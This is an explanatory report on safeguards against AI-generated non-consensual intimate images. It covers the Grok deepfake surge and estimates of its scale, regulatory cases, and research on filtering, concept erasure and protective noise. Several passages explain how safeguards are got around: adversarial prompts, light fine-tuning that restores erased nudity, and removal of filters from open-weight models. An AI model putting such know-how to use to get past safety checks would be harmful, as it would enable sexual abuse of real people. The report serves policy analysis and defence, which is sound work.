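Once the generator has made a picture, a classifier can check it before the user receives it, however the request was worded. The developer can also compare the picture with the uploaded photo and find that the same woman has been undressed. A social platform can't do this because it has only the finished picture. However, even the best of the three classifiers in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* disagreed with human labels on about a tenth of generated images. Software can also alter a picture instead of blocking it.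 In one example from *SafeEditor* (2025), a model finds a nude figure in a generated image and covers it with clothing such as a kimono.

Most chatbots return the picture privately. A developer that also runs a social network can publish it automatically, as X did with Grok's pictures. Switching off automatic publishing wouldn't stop the man from making pictures of Joanne, but he would have to find an audience himself.

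After the attempt, the developer can suspend the man's account and keep his request, the photo and the result as evidence. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it. There is no such duty for images of adults, so the developer needn't tell anyone about Joanne, and it probably doesn't know who she is. Reports need enough detail for police to act on. According to Dupré, NCMEC has said that xAI almost always leaves key information out of its reports, which makes more than 90% of them useless.

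Several checks are better than one because an abusive request has to pass them all. If the text check, the model's refusal and the output check each missed one abusive request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, one in a thousand would get through. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a request that is ambiguous to one check is often ambiguous to the next, so more would get through. Users can also retry. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a user who makes a hundred attempts has about a 10% chance of getting a picture, and if one in a hundred succeeds, the chance is about 63%. Suspending accounts after a few refusals therefore prevents some pictures by limiting the number of attempts.

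### What Grok allowed

The largest known failure of such checks began in late December 2025, when xAI gave Grok a feature for editing photos. Anyone could reply to a post on X that contained a photo and ask Grok's public account to change it, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. One public reply could therefore create and publish a sexual deepfake, which had previously required someone to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere.

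xAI already had a written rule against pornographic depictions of real people. It had also introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot.

Requests to Grok surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture it had generated of him in a bikini. By 8 January, Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times).

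Many of the people in the photos had not asked for this. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a ballerina costume. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same pictures, and Grok fulfilled them.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted in early January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post came from the chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

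### How many images it made

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual.

| Who counted | Images examined | Sexualised share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women |
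| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million, from 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million | Men, women or children in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |

All three used AI models to sort the images. The New York Times and AI Forensics also checked some of them by hand.

Sampling error explains little of the gap between 41% and 65%. The higher figure comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. The difference in definitions matters much more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, included men and ordinary swimwear, so its definition would cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative.

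None of these counts measures consent. CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so its total may include people who were already in swimwear and people who asked for pictures of themselves. The data therefore don't fully support the headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Qiwei and colleagues similarly overstate the AI Forensics study when they cite it for the claim that undressing people without consent was Grok's main use. Bouchaud measured what people in the finished pictures were wearing, not what Grok had removed, and many posts that mentioned Grok didn't ask for an image.

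The estimate for children is uncertain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is CCDH's central estimate rather than a minimum. CCDH's definition also includes swimwear, so it may cover some pictures that aren't illegal. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate, though most of those images came from before the surge.

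The lowest estimate is that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. By comparison, the website MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at its peak.

### What X restricted and what later tests found

On 8–9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still undress people, according to Futurism. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including paying users, could use the account to put real people into revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to block the generation of such pictures wherever they are illegal.

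When Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January, the restrictions on Grok's X account didn't cover its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On X, Grok was by then ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Removing the existing pictures took longer. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Some pictures could still be opened at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

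Reuters ran the clearest retest in January 2026, when nine of its reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. The test harmed nobody because the reporters had agreed to it, but Grok had no information showing this.

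*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, the largest study after the restrictions, covers public conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok fulfilled a request for an intimate image of a real person in 1,526 (3.05%) of the 50,041 conversations in which it made an image. In 42.2% of those 1,526, the user asked Grok to remove clothes or show more of the body, which X had said in January it would prevent.

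CCDH's figure of 65% of images and the later study's 3% can't show how much the restrictions reduced the abuse, because the two studies counted different things. The later study counted only cases that involved an explicit request and that a person had confirmed, whereas CCDH counted anything that looked sexual. The later study's researchers also had no data from before the restrictions. The 3% isn't a failure rate either, because the sample leaves out conversations in which Grok refused to make an image.

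The study's 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for 20.3% of the cases. Suspending those nine early on would have prevented up to about 310 cases, if they hadn't come back under other names.

In June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some were photorealistic and others stylised, and some disappeared after WIRED asked about them. The finding shows that xAI was still hosting such images, but not how often Grok was still generating them.

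The episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on safeguards, because the same product ran with loose rules and then with tighter ones. The company sharply reduced the number of images within days by limiting who could use the feature, without any improvement in detection. It is harder to tell how much the rule about real people added, because the paywall had already removed most users and public interest may have been fading anyway.

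### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026 the main investigations were still open. Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The investigation therefore covers pictures that appeared on X, but not those made in Grok's app and never shared.

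The Online Safety Act treats AI pictures that users share on a social network like any other post. But according to the law firm Katten, its definition of covered services leaves out a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. The British government promised in February to bring such chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

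Ofcom also planned its own test of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which Ofcom last updated on 14 October, contains no results from that test. In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and dropped, for now, the duties that specifically protect children from harmful material. It had not yet issued even provisional findings against X, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

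The European Commission opened its own case against X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December, Vergnolle treated the case as unresolved and asked whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Brazil and California opened inquiries in January, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026).

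Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in safeguards from the start, and that there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. This comes from InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of WIRED's reporting.

The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia accuse SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. They also allege that the company built spicy mode to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). SpaceX replied that users had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections, and that it had promptly tightened them. Some users may have worked around the protections,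 but during the surge many people simply asked in public and Grok complied.

Victims have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, and three teenagers in Tennessee. According to Dupré, abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of the teenagers. An important question in such cases is whether Section 230, which protects companies from liability for users' posts, also covers a picture the company's own model made. Victims can argue that it doesn't, because the user supplied only a photo and a sentence.

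SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. Clubic attributes the whole sum to legal risk from Grok, but according to the Ukrainian summary, it also covers other claims.

### How other assistants compare

Written policies are a poor guide to how a product behaves. OpenAI and Google both prohibit non-consensual intimate images, but xAI had a comparable rule throughout the surge. Descriptions of the actual checks are more useful. OpenAI's March 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation lists refusals by the chat model, blocks on requests and on finished images, and stricter protection for minors. A system card is the developer's own account of a model's risks and tests, so outsiders still need to check whether the safeguards work.

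Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. The similar requests make this the best direct comparison, but the sample was small, and Reuters ran the test only weeks into the Grok scandal, when other companies had strong reason to be careful.

A WIRED investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women so that they appeared in bikinis. InternetUA reported that by June 2026 ChatGPT and Claude immediately blocked the kind of requests that Grok still accepted. Claude's result is weak evidence about image editing, since Anthropic has developed it mainly as a text model. Neither report gives the number of attempts, so there is no failure rate to compare with Grok's.

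In the one test with matching requests, Grok agreed to most of them and its competitors to none, which suggests that safe image editors are possible. Not all of the competitors have solved the problem, however. The bikini cases suggest that their safeguards are weakest when a picture is sexualised but not nude, which is also where the law is least clear.

### Adult modes, lawful nudity and proof of consent

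Some companies want their models to make sexual content for adults. Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, then postponed the launch. The case for such modes is that erotica about invented people is legal in many countries and has no victim. Ding and colleagues note that advocates expect these modes to lead to more sexual deepfakes.

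The advocates' worry is technically sound, because a model that makes nudes of invented people has most of the ability it needs to make nudes of real ones. The victim's protection therefore depends on software that distinguishes between the two. A developer could reduce the risk by disabling photo uploads in adult mode. That would protect Joanne, whose face the model has presumably never learned, but a model could still draw a celebrity from her name alone. In August 2025 The Verge reported that spicy mode had produced a topless video of a famous singer when the user hadn't asked for nudity.

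Blocking all nudity would be safer for victims but would also stop lawful uses. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction, and a painter may want a reference for a nude. Qiwei and colleagues warn of tools that censor legitimate expression, including artistic nudity made with AI. A rule against sexual edits of uploaded photos of real people would still let the painter generate a reference of an invented person. It could block the surgeon's image, though, because software may not distinguish a medical edit from a sexual one. Hospitals could use a separate service with verified users.

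In the study of Grok after the restrictions, under 4% of the fulfilled requests presented the person in the photo as the user, so a ban on intimate edits in a public reply feature would have denied very few consenting users something they legitimately wanted. The share could be higher elsewhere, because people may be more willing to edit intimate pictures of themselves in a private chat than in public on X.

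The alternative is to allow edits if the person shown proves that she agrees. OpenAI's video app Sora used a version of this in 2025, when it required users to record themselves and give permission before others could put them in videos. Joanne's acquaintance couldn't have passed such a test with a single wedding photo. But a recording doesn't prove that a woman agreed to every later picture, and a controlling partner could pressure her into making it. The company would also have to store or process facial data, which raises the same privacy problems as face matching.

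The dispute over explicit images has narrowed. According to Dupré, SpaceX said in November that it intended Grok to refuse all requests for explicit pictures of real people or children, even though xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in court. Companies still disagree about images of people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses. Banning such images of anyone but the user would inconvenience some shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. Relying on proof of consent seems more reasonable for these images than for nudes, because a mistake does less harm.

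### Testing models for child abuse imagery

Reuters could test Grok on adults because its reporters used their own photos, but nobody can run an equivalent test with children. British law covers images of invented children as well as real ones, so a tester whose request succeeded could be committing a crime. In the US, federal law has no general exemption for safety testing.

Developers therefore test indirectly. They can check whether the language model refuses a request, ending the test before the system generates an image. They can also test adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children separately. Neither method shows what the whole system would produce if an abusive request got past the first checks, which is what a developer most needs to know before release.

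In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model will generate child abuse images. The government said experts would help design rules to keep the material secure and protect the testers' wellbeing. It also said the change would allow tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults.

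The proposal permits testing but doesn't require it, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be compulsory. A British authorisation also wouldn't protect a company from prosecution in the US, where many of the largest developers are based. No results from authorised testers appear to be public yet, so outsiders mostly learn that a safeguard has failed once the pictures are in circulation. In January the IWF reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

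## Safeguards in models that anyone can download

If the man had downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home instead of using a nudification tool, none of a hosted service's checks would have applied, because the developer would never have received his request, Joanne's photo or the result. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users can leave it out because it is separate software. Ding and Suresh add that many tools for making sexual deepfakes take only a photo, so there is no text to check for abusive words.

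Louk points out that the owner of a closed model can add safeguards later or restrict access, as X did with Grok, but nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Any safeguard for a downloadable model therefore has to be in the training pictures, the model's weights (the numbers it learns from those pictures), the websites that distribute models, or the victim's own photo.

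### Filtering the training data

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, often billions of them. If developers remove every picture of something before training, the model should be unable to draw it. They can remove known child abuse images, all sexual images or all images of children.

Known abuse images are the easiest to find in training data, because developers can compare hashes of the pictures with the lists that child-protection organisations keep. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web, which developers used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included more than 3,200 links to suspected child abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list,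 withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other organisations, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original.

Developers have no comparable list for adults because, as Ding and Suresh note, a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Even a perfect list would do little to protect Joanne, because a model can learn what naked bodies look like from consensual pornography, and the man supplies her face himself.

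To protect a woman from sexual deepfakes, developers would have to remove nudity from the training data altogether. Stability AI tried something close to this with Stable Diffusion 2, leaving out pictures that a classifier had scored as likely to be sexual. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found the model could still generate sexually explicit images. The paper also describes an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people and then couldn't get it to draw anyone. This is effective, but most users want an image generator that can draw people.

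#### A test of filtering out children

Removing known abuse images from training data doesn't prevent a model from generating new ones, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pornography of adults may be able to combine the two. Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers to remove images of children from any training data that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations.

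Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering pictures of children out of training data works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding these pictures. The best one found 93.9% of them but also wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a collection of billions, missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the training data.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million. They couldn't ethically or legally try to generate abuse images, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a substitute, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. Paid raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

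With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts (small collection) and 9 (large collection) to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the success rate for each picture, so 12 attempts correspond to a rate of about 23%. Each picture takes seconds to generate. The filter had some effect, since the children in the pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without it.

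A short round of extra training on ordinary pictures of children removed most of that obstacle. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers trained the models to reproduce the face of a particular child, which is the part of the experiment closest to a sexual deepfake.

A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers tested an older version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses.

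Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. That is fair if the user is willing to train the model further, but someone who only types prompts needs a few more attempts, which is a small inconvenience. Nudity might be harder than glasses for a model to combine with something it has rarely seen, which this experiment can't rule out. But commercial models train on far more pictures, so more of the unwanted ones would get past the filter.

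Filtering also has drawbacks for ordinary users. When prompted for a "mother", the filtered models drew older women. One model also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds contain children.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from a finished model, a process called concept erasure.

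Generators like Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step the model predicts which part of the picture is noise, and the prompt influences that prediction. Let *P*₀ be the prediction without a prompt and *P*ₙ the prediction with the prompt "nudity". The difference, *P*ₙ − *P*₀, is what the word contributes. A common method trains the model to respond to that prompt with a different prediction:

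*P*₀ − λ(*P*ₙ − *P*₀)

Here λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. The minus sign reverses the word's effect, so asking for nudity now steers the picture away from it. Other methods directly edit the weights that link words to parts of the picture.

Erasure can fail if someone finds a prompt that still produces the erased concept, or if further training brings the concept back. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Erased but Recoverable*. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including their own, SHACE. They then trained each model a little further on four photos of a dog, as a user might do to get pictures of a pet. The table shows how often four of the models produced pictures that a detector classified as nudity. Adversarial prompts are ones that software has optimised to get around the erasure.

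| Method | Ordinary prompts, before and after the dog photos | Adversarial prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 76% → 91% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% |

Co-Erasing looked almost perfect until the model learned about an unrelated dog. The user in this test wasn't even trying to undo the erasure.

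The percentages probably exaggerate how much real nudity the models produced. Li and colleagues counted a picture as a failure even if the detector found only bare feet, armpits or a belly, rather than breasts or genitals. *VisualErase* (2026), which proposes another erasure method, reports that the same detector often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. The increases are more informative than the percentages themselves, because Li and colleagues used the same detector on each model before and after the dog photos.

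Because further training changes some parts of a model less than others, SHACE leaves 30 of the most stable parts alone and makes its changes elsewhere, so that later training is less likely to reverse them. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of parts matters less than this explanation implies. When they erased guns instead of nudity, leaving 30 randomly chosen parts alone worked about as well against ordinary prompts, with 4% failures after the dog photos compared with 6% for SHACE. SHACE was clearly better only against adversarial prompts, with 16% failures compared with 42% for the random choice.

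*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some erasure methods that resist adversarial prompts noticeably worsen unrelated pictures and need a lot of computing power. Methods that edit the weights directly need less computing power but often fail against such prompts. The paper presents its own method as a way to avoid this trade-off.

None of these methods stops a user who deliberately teaches the model the missing concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor comparable methods can guarantee protection against this. Someone who wants to generate nudes can retrain the model on existing nude images, which are easy to find, or download an older version with nothing erased.

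Researchers can also erase a person from a model, so that it no longer draws them when a prompt gives their name. *VisualErase* tests this on Taylor Swift. Erasure could protect celebrities from casual users, but not Joanne, whom the model hasn't learned to draw.

### Websites that host models of real people

Few people train a model themselves if they can download one that does what they want. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a popular website for sharing image generators, hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-on files. Someone trains an add-on with photographs of one person, sometimes as few as 20, and others load it on top of an ordinary model to generate pictures of that person.

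The researchers also examined a narrower set of more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest general website for sharing AI models. They found about 2,000 that depicted real people, 96% of them women. Not all were famous, and one woman depicted in a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These counts include any model that can draw a real person, whether or not people use it for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 77 had the tag "nude". Ding and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite the study as evidence of tens of thousands of models designed to produce NCII. The tags probably understate sexual use, though, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, and nobody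 can count what people make at home.

#### What the hosts prohibited

At the time of the count, Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its website more than the models. An uploader could offer a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed, even if the description hinted at what else the model could do. Hugging Face had a stricter rule that prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. But it still hosted almost 200 of the models the researchers identified, and seemed to remove them mainly when somebody complained.

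The code-sharing website GitHub hosts older face-swapping software. Ding and Suresh note that one such project, FaceSwap, declares "zero tolerance" for sexual use but has no technical barrier against it.

Hosts can enforce a rule when they try. Civitai prohibited photorealistic models of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found none when they searched names and descriptions. The search could have missed disguised models, but the contrast with the thousands of openly labelled models of women is still large. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month.

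In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Qiwei and colleagues write that the models "simply migrated" to Hugging Face, but give no number. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them, about one for every seven that Civitai had hosted at the end of 2024. The share that moved is probably higher, since others may have gone to places where journalists didn't look. But a model in an obscure archive is harder to find than one on a website with search tags, sample pictures and user ratings, so the ban probably reduced casual use, though no published study has measured by how much.

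Hugging Face's rules already prohibited the models that moved there, which suggests that enforcement matters more than the wording of the rules. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person, and that they ban repeat offenders. Such bans could remove many models at once, because only 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models, and one had uploaded 975. Bans would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

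These rules protect celebrities better than private individuals. If the man trains an add-on with the pictures on Joanne's profile and keeps it on his computer, no host receives it. With a general-purpose editing model, he doesn't need an add-on because the wedding photo is enough.

### Protective noise on the photo

Joanne could also try to protect her photo before she posts it. Several research groups have developed software designed to make AI edits fail by adding noise too faint for most people to notice.

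Many image editors first convert a photo into a compressed description, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works from. A typical method searches for noise that, when added to the photo, moves this description as far as possible from the original, while changing each colour value only slightly, such as by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The two photos look nearly the same to a person, but the editor works from a badly distorted description and should return a spoiled picture.

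Tools meant to protect images from AI editing have had disappointing results. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested three well-known ones, PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, already an old model. In most cases the edited picture still looked good and followed the prompt. Most other evidence comes from researchers proposing their own methods, who therefore have an interest in showing that earlier ones fail.

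#### Newer editors and smaller photos

Phone photos often have 10 million pixels or more, and editors usually shrink them first. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the protective noise. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this on FLUX.2, a recent family of open-weight editors. They edited each photo with and without protection and scored how different the results looked, with 0 meaning identical. One earlier protection scored 0.19 when they halved the photo's width before editing, but only 0.08 when they reduced the width to an eighth.

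Their own method repeatedly strengthens the noise at whichever size it is weakest. On one FLUX.2 model, its average score was at least 0.46 at every size they tested, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. In a smaller test, compressing the shrunken photo as an ordinary JPEG reduced the method's worst score from 0.40 to 0.15. Social platforms routinely compress uploaded photos, so the protection on Joanne's picture might have been much weaker by the time the man saved it.

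Some evidence suggests that noise can survive processing. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that its protection kept 92.9% of its effect after software tried to clean the photo, while other methods kept between 38.5% and 48.4%. Those tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an even older version than the one in the independent test. *Copying As Defense* (2026) warns that noise designed for one family of models may not work on its successors, and that noise which prevents one kind of edit may do little against another. Guo and colleagues, for instance, asked for a snowy scene and a watercolour, which doesn't show whether the noise would stop a model from removing someone's clothes. A distorted nude would also harm Joanne if her colleagues still recognised her.

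#### Noise that triggers a refusal

Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found that earlier protections had very little effect on the commercial editors GPT-Image (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). They instead add noise that makes a photo resemble prohibited material, such as gore, to the software that checks uploads. The service then refuses to edit the photo, whatever the user asks for, rather than producing a spoiled edit. This worked more than 88% of the time on all three services.

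The method depends on a check that a user can remove from an open-weight model, so it can't protect Joanne from someone who runs a model at home. It could still help against hosted editors whose rules about clothing are weak, as Grok's were. But it would also stop Joanne from editing her own photo with those services, and other moderation software might mistake the photo for something prohibited.

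Whatever kind of protective noise Joanne uses, the man needs only one unprotected photo. She would have to treat every picture before anyone posted it, including those friends took at the wedding, and she can do nothing about copies people have already saved. A protected photo also keeps the same noise for as long as it stays online, while the models that might edit it keep changing.

### Can anyone contain an unsafe release?

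The case for pessimism starts with how little it costs to copy a model. Once a model that can produce sexual deepfakes is public, people can keep it forever, remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Louk compares such models to Pandora's box. Only one person has to undo a filter or an erasure, because everyone else can download the result.

In August 2024, Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face. Other users re-uploaded copies, and Hawkins and colleagues found that the model was still receiving more than three million downloads a month there. Download counts include automated requests, so this doesn't mean three million people, but withdrawing the model clearly didn't make it hard to get.

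The reply is that a model's existence doesn't determine how many people abuse it. Most people won't install unfamiliar software, search an archive for the right files and put up with poor results. Open-weight models could make sexual images of real people for years before such images surged on X, where Grok made them more convenient to produce.

Model quality also seems to matter. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model that made better pictures. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons in the researchers' sample of new Civitai uploads were for generating real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but it suggests that each better release attracts people who hadn't used the last one. If so, developers can still prevent some abuse by putting safeguards into their next model, even though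 the old ones remain available. Those safeguards will prevent less abuse if further training easily removes them, as it has with most of those tested so far.

The two arguments are compatible. Nobody can take a model away from a determined man with a good computer, but hosts and developers can influence how many less determined people use one. The reply is weakest where somebody else does the technical work. Louk traces the spread of nudification websites since 2023 to operators who retrained open models and added a simple upload page. The man who saved Joanne's wedding photo used a tool of this kind, so he never had to find, install or retrain a model.

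## Bans on nudification tools and pressure on the companies that serve them

Joanne's acquaintance needed a service to run the model for him. Lawmakers have begun to ban such services, and prosecutors and campaigners are pressuring the companies that advertise them, host them and process their payments. If a ban or this pressure had kept the tool out of his reach, he might never have made the twenty pictures.

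### Three ways to define a tool

A ban can cover software designed to undress people in images, software marketed for that purpose, or any software capable of it. This choice has little effect on dedicated undressing apps but greatly affects which other software is banned.

| Tool | Made for the purpose | Marketed for it | Capable of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing app | Covered | Covered, unless the operator advertises it as something else | Covered |
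| General image editor | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it can produce realistic nudity |
| Open-weight model | Not covered, unless somebody retrained it for this | Depends on how the uploader describes it | Covered if it can produce realistic nudity |
| Chatbot with weak filters | Probably not covered | Covered only if the company promotes this use | Covered |

Marketing is the easiest of the three to prove. RAINN told Minnesota legislators about advertisements with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which would be clear evidence in court. But an operator can delete the slogan and call the same software an outfit changer. A test based on purpose still covers the renamed app, although prosecutors need other evidence, such as internal messages or what the software does with an ordinary photo.

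A capability test avoids these arguments about intent, but it covers much of the image-generation industry, so legislators who use one need a way to exempt general-purpose developers. The EU exempts developers with good safeguards, and Minnesota exempts tools that require skill from the user.

### The European Union's ban

The EU added its ban on nudification tools to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission announced on 2 December 2026 that the ban had started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits supplying an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a parallel clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

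For a dedicated undressing app, the intended purpose is enough. The supplier of a chatbot or general editor breaks the rule only if all of the following are true:

- Such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works.
- Users can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

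The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated pictures, and detecting abusive accounts. These safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A developer can therefore stay within the law even if its filter occasionally fails, but not if it ignores reports of failures.

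The EU ban allows a tool that makes nude images if its supplier has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The tool in Joanne's case had no way to do this. The ban also doesn't cover medical simulations and virtual try-on apps if the person consents or the picture exposes no intimate parts. It would not have covered many of the pictures Grok made in January, because they showed people in ordinary bikinis, which don't expose intimate parts.

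Open-weight models are harder to classify. In April, while the text was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned that a ban could make open-source providers liable for other people's misuse. The final wording partly addresses this concern by considering how a developer releases a system and excusing results that require significant modification of it. It doesn't specify whether loading a small add-on file trained on one woman's photos counts as significant modification. Because the Act regulates AI "systems", a developer who publishes only a model's weights could also argue that they aren't yet a system.

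The ban does little about individual users. It prohibits a "deployer" from using a system to make such pictures, but the AI Act's definition excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The man who used a tool at home to undress Joanne in a photo would not break this law, although the tool's operator would.

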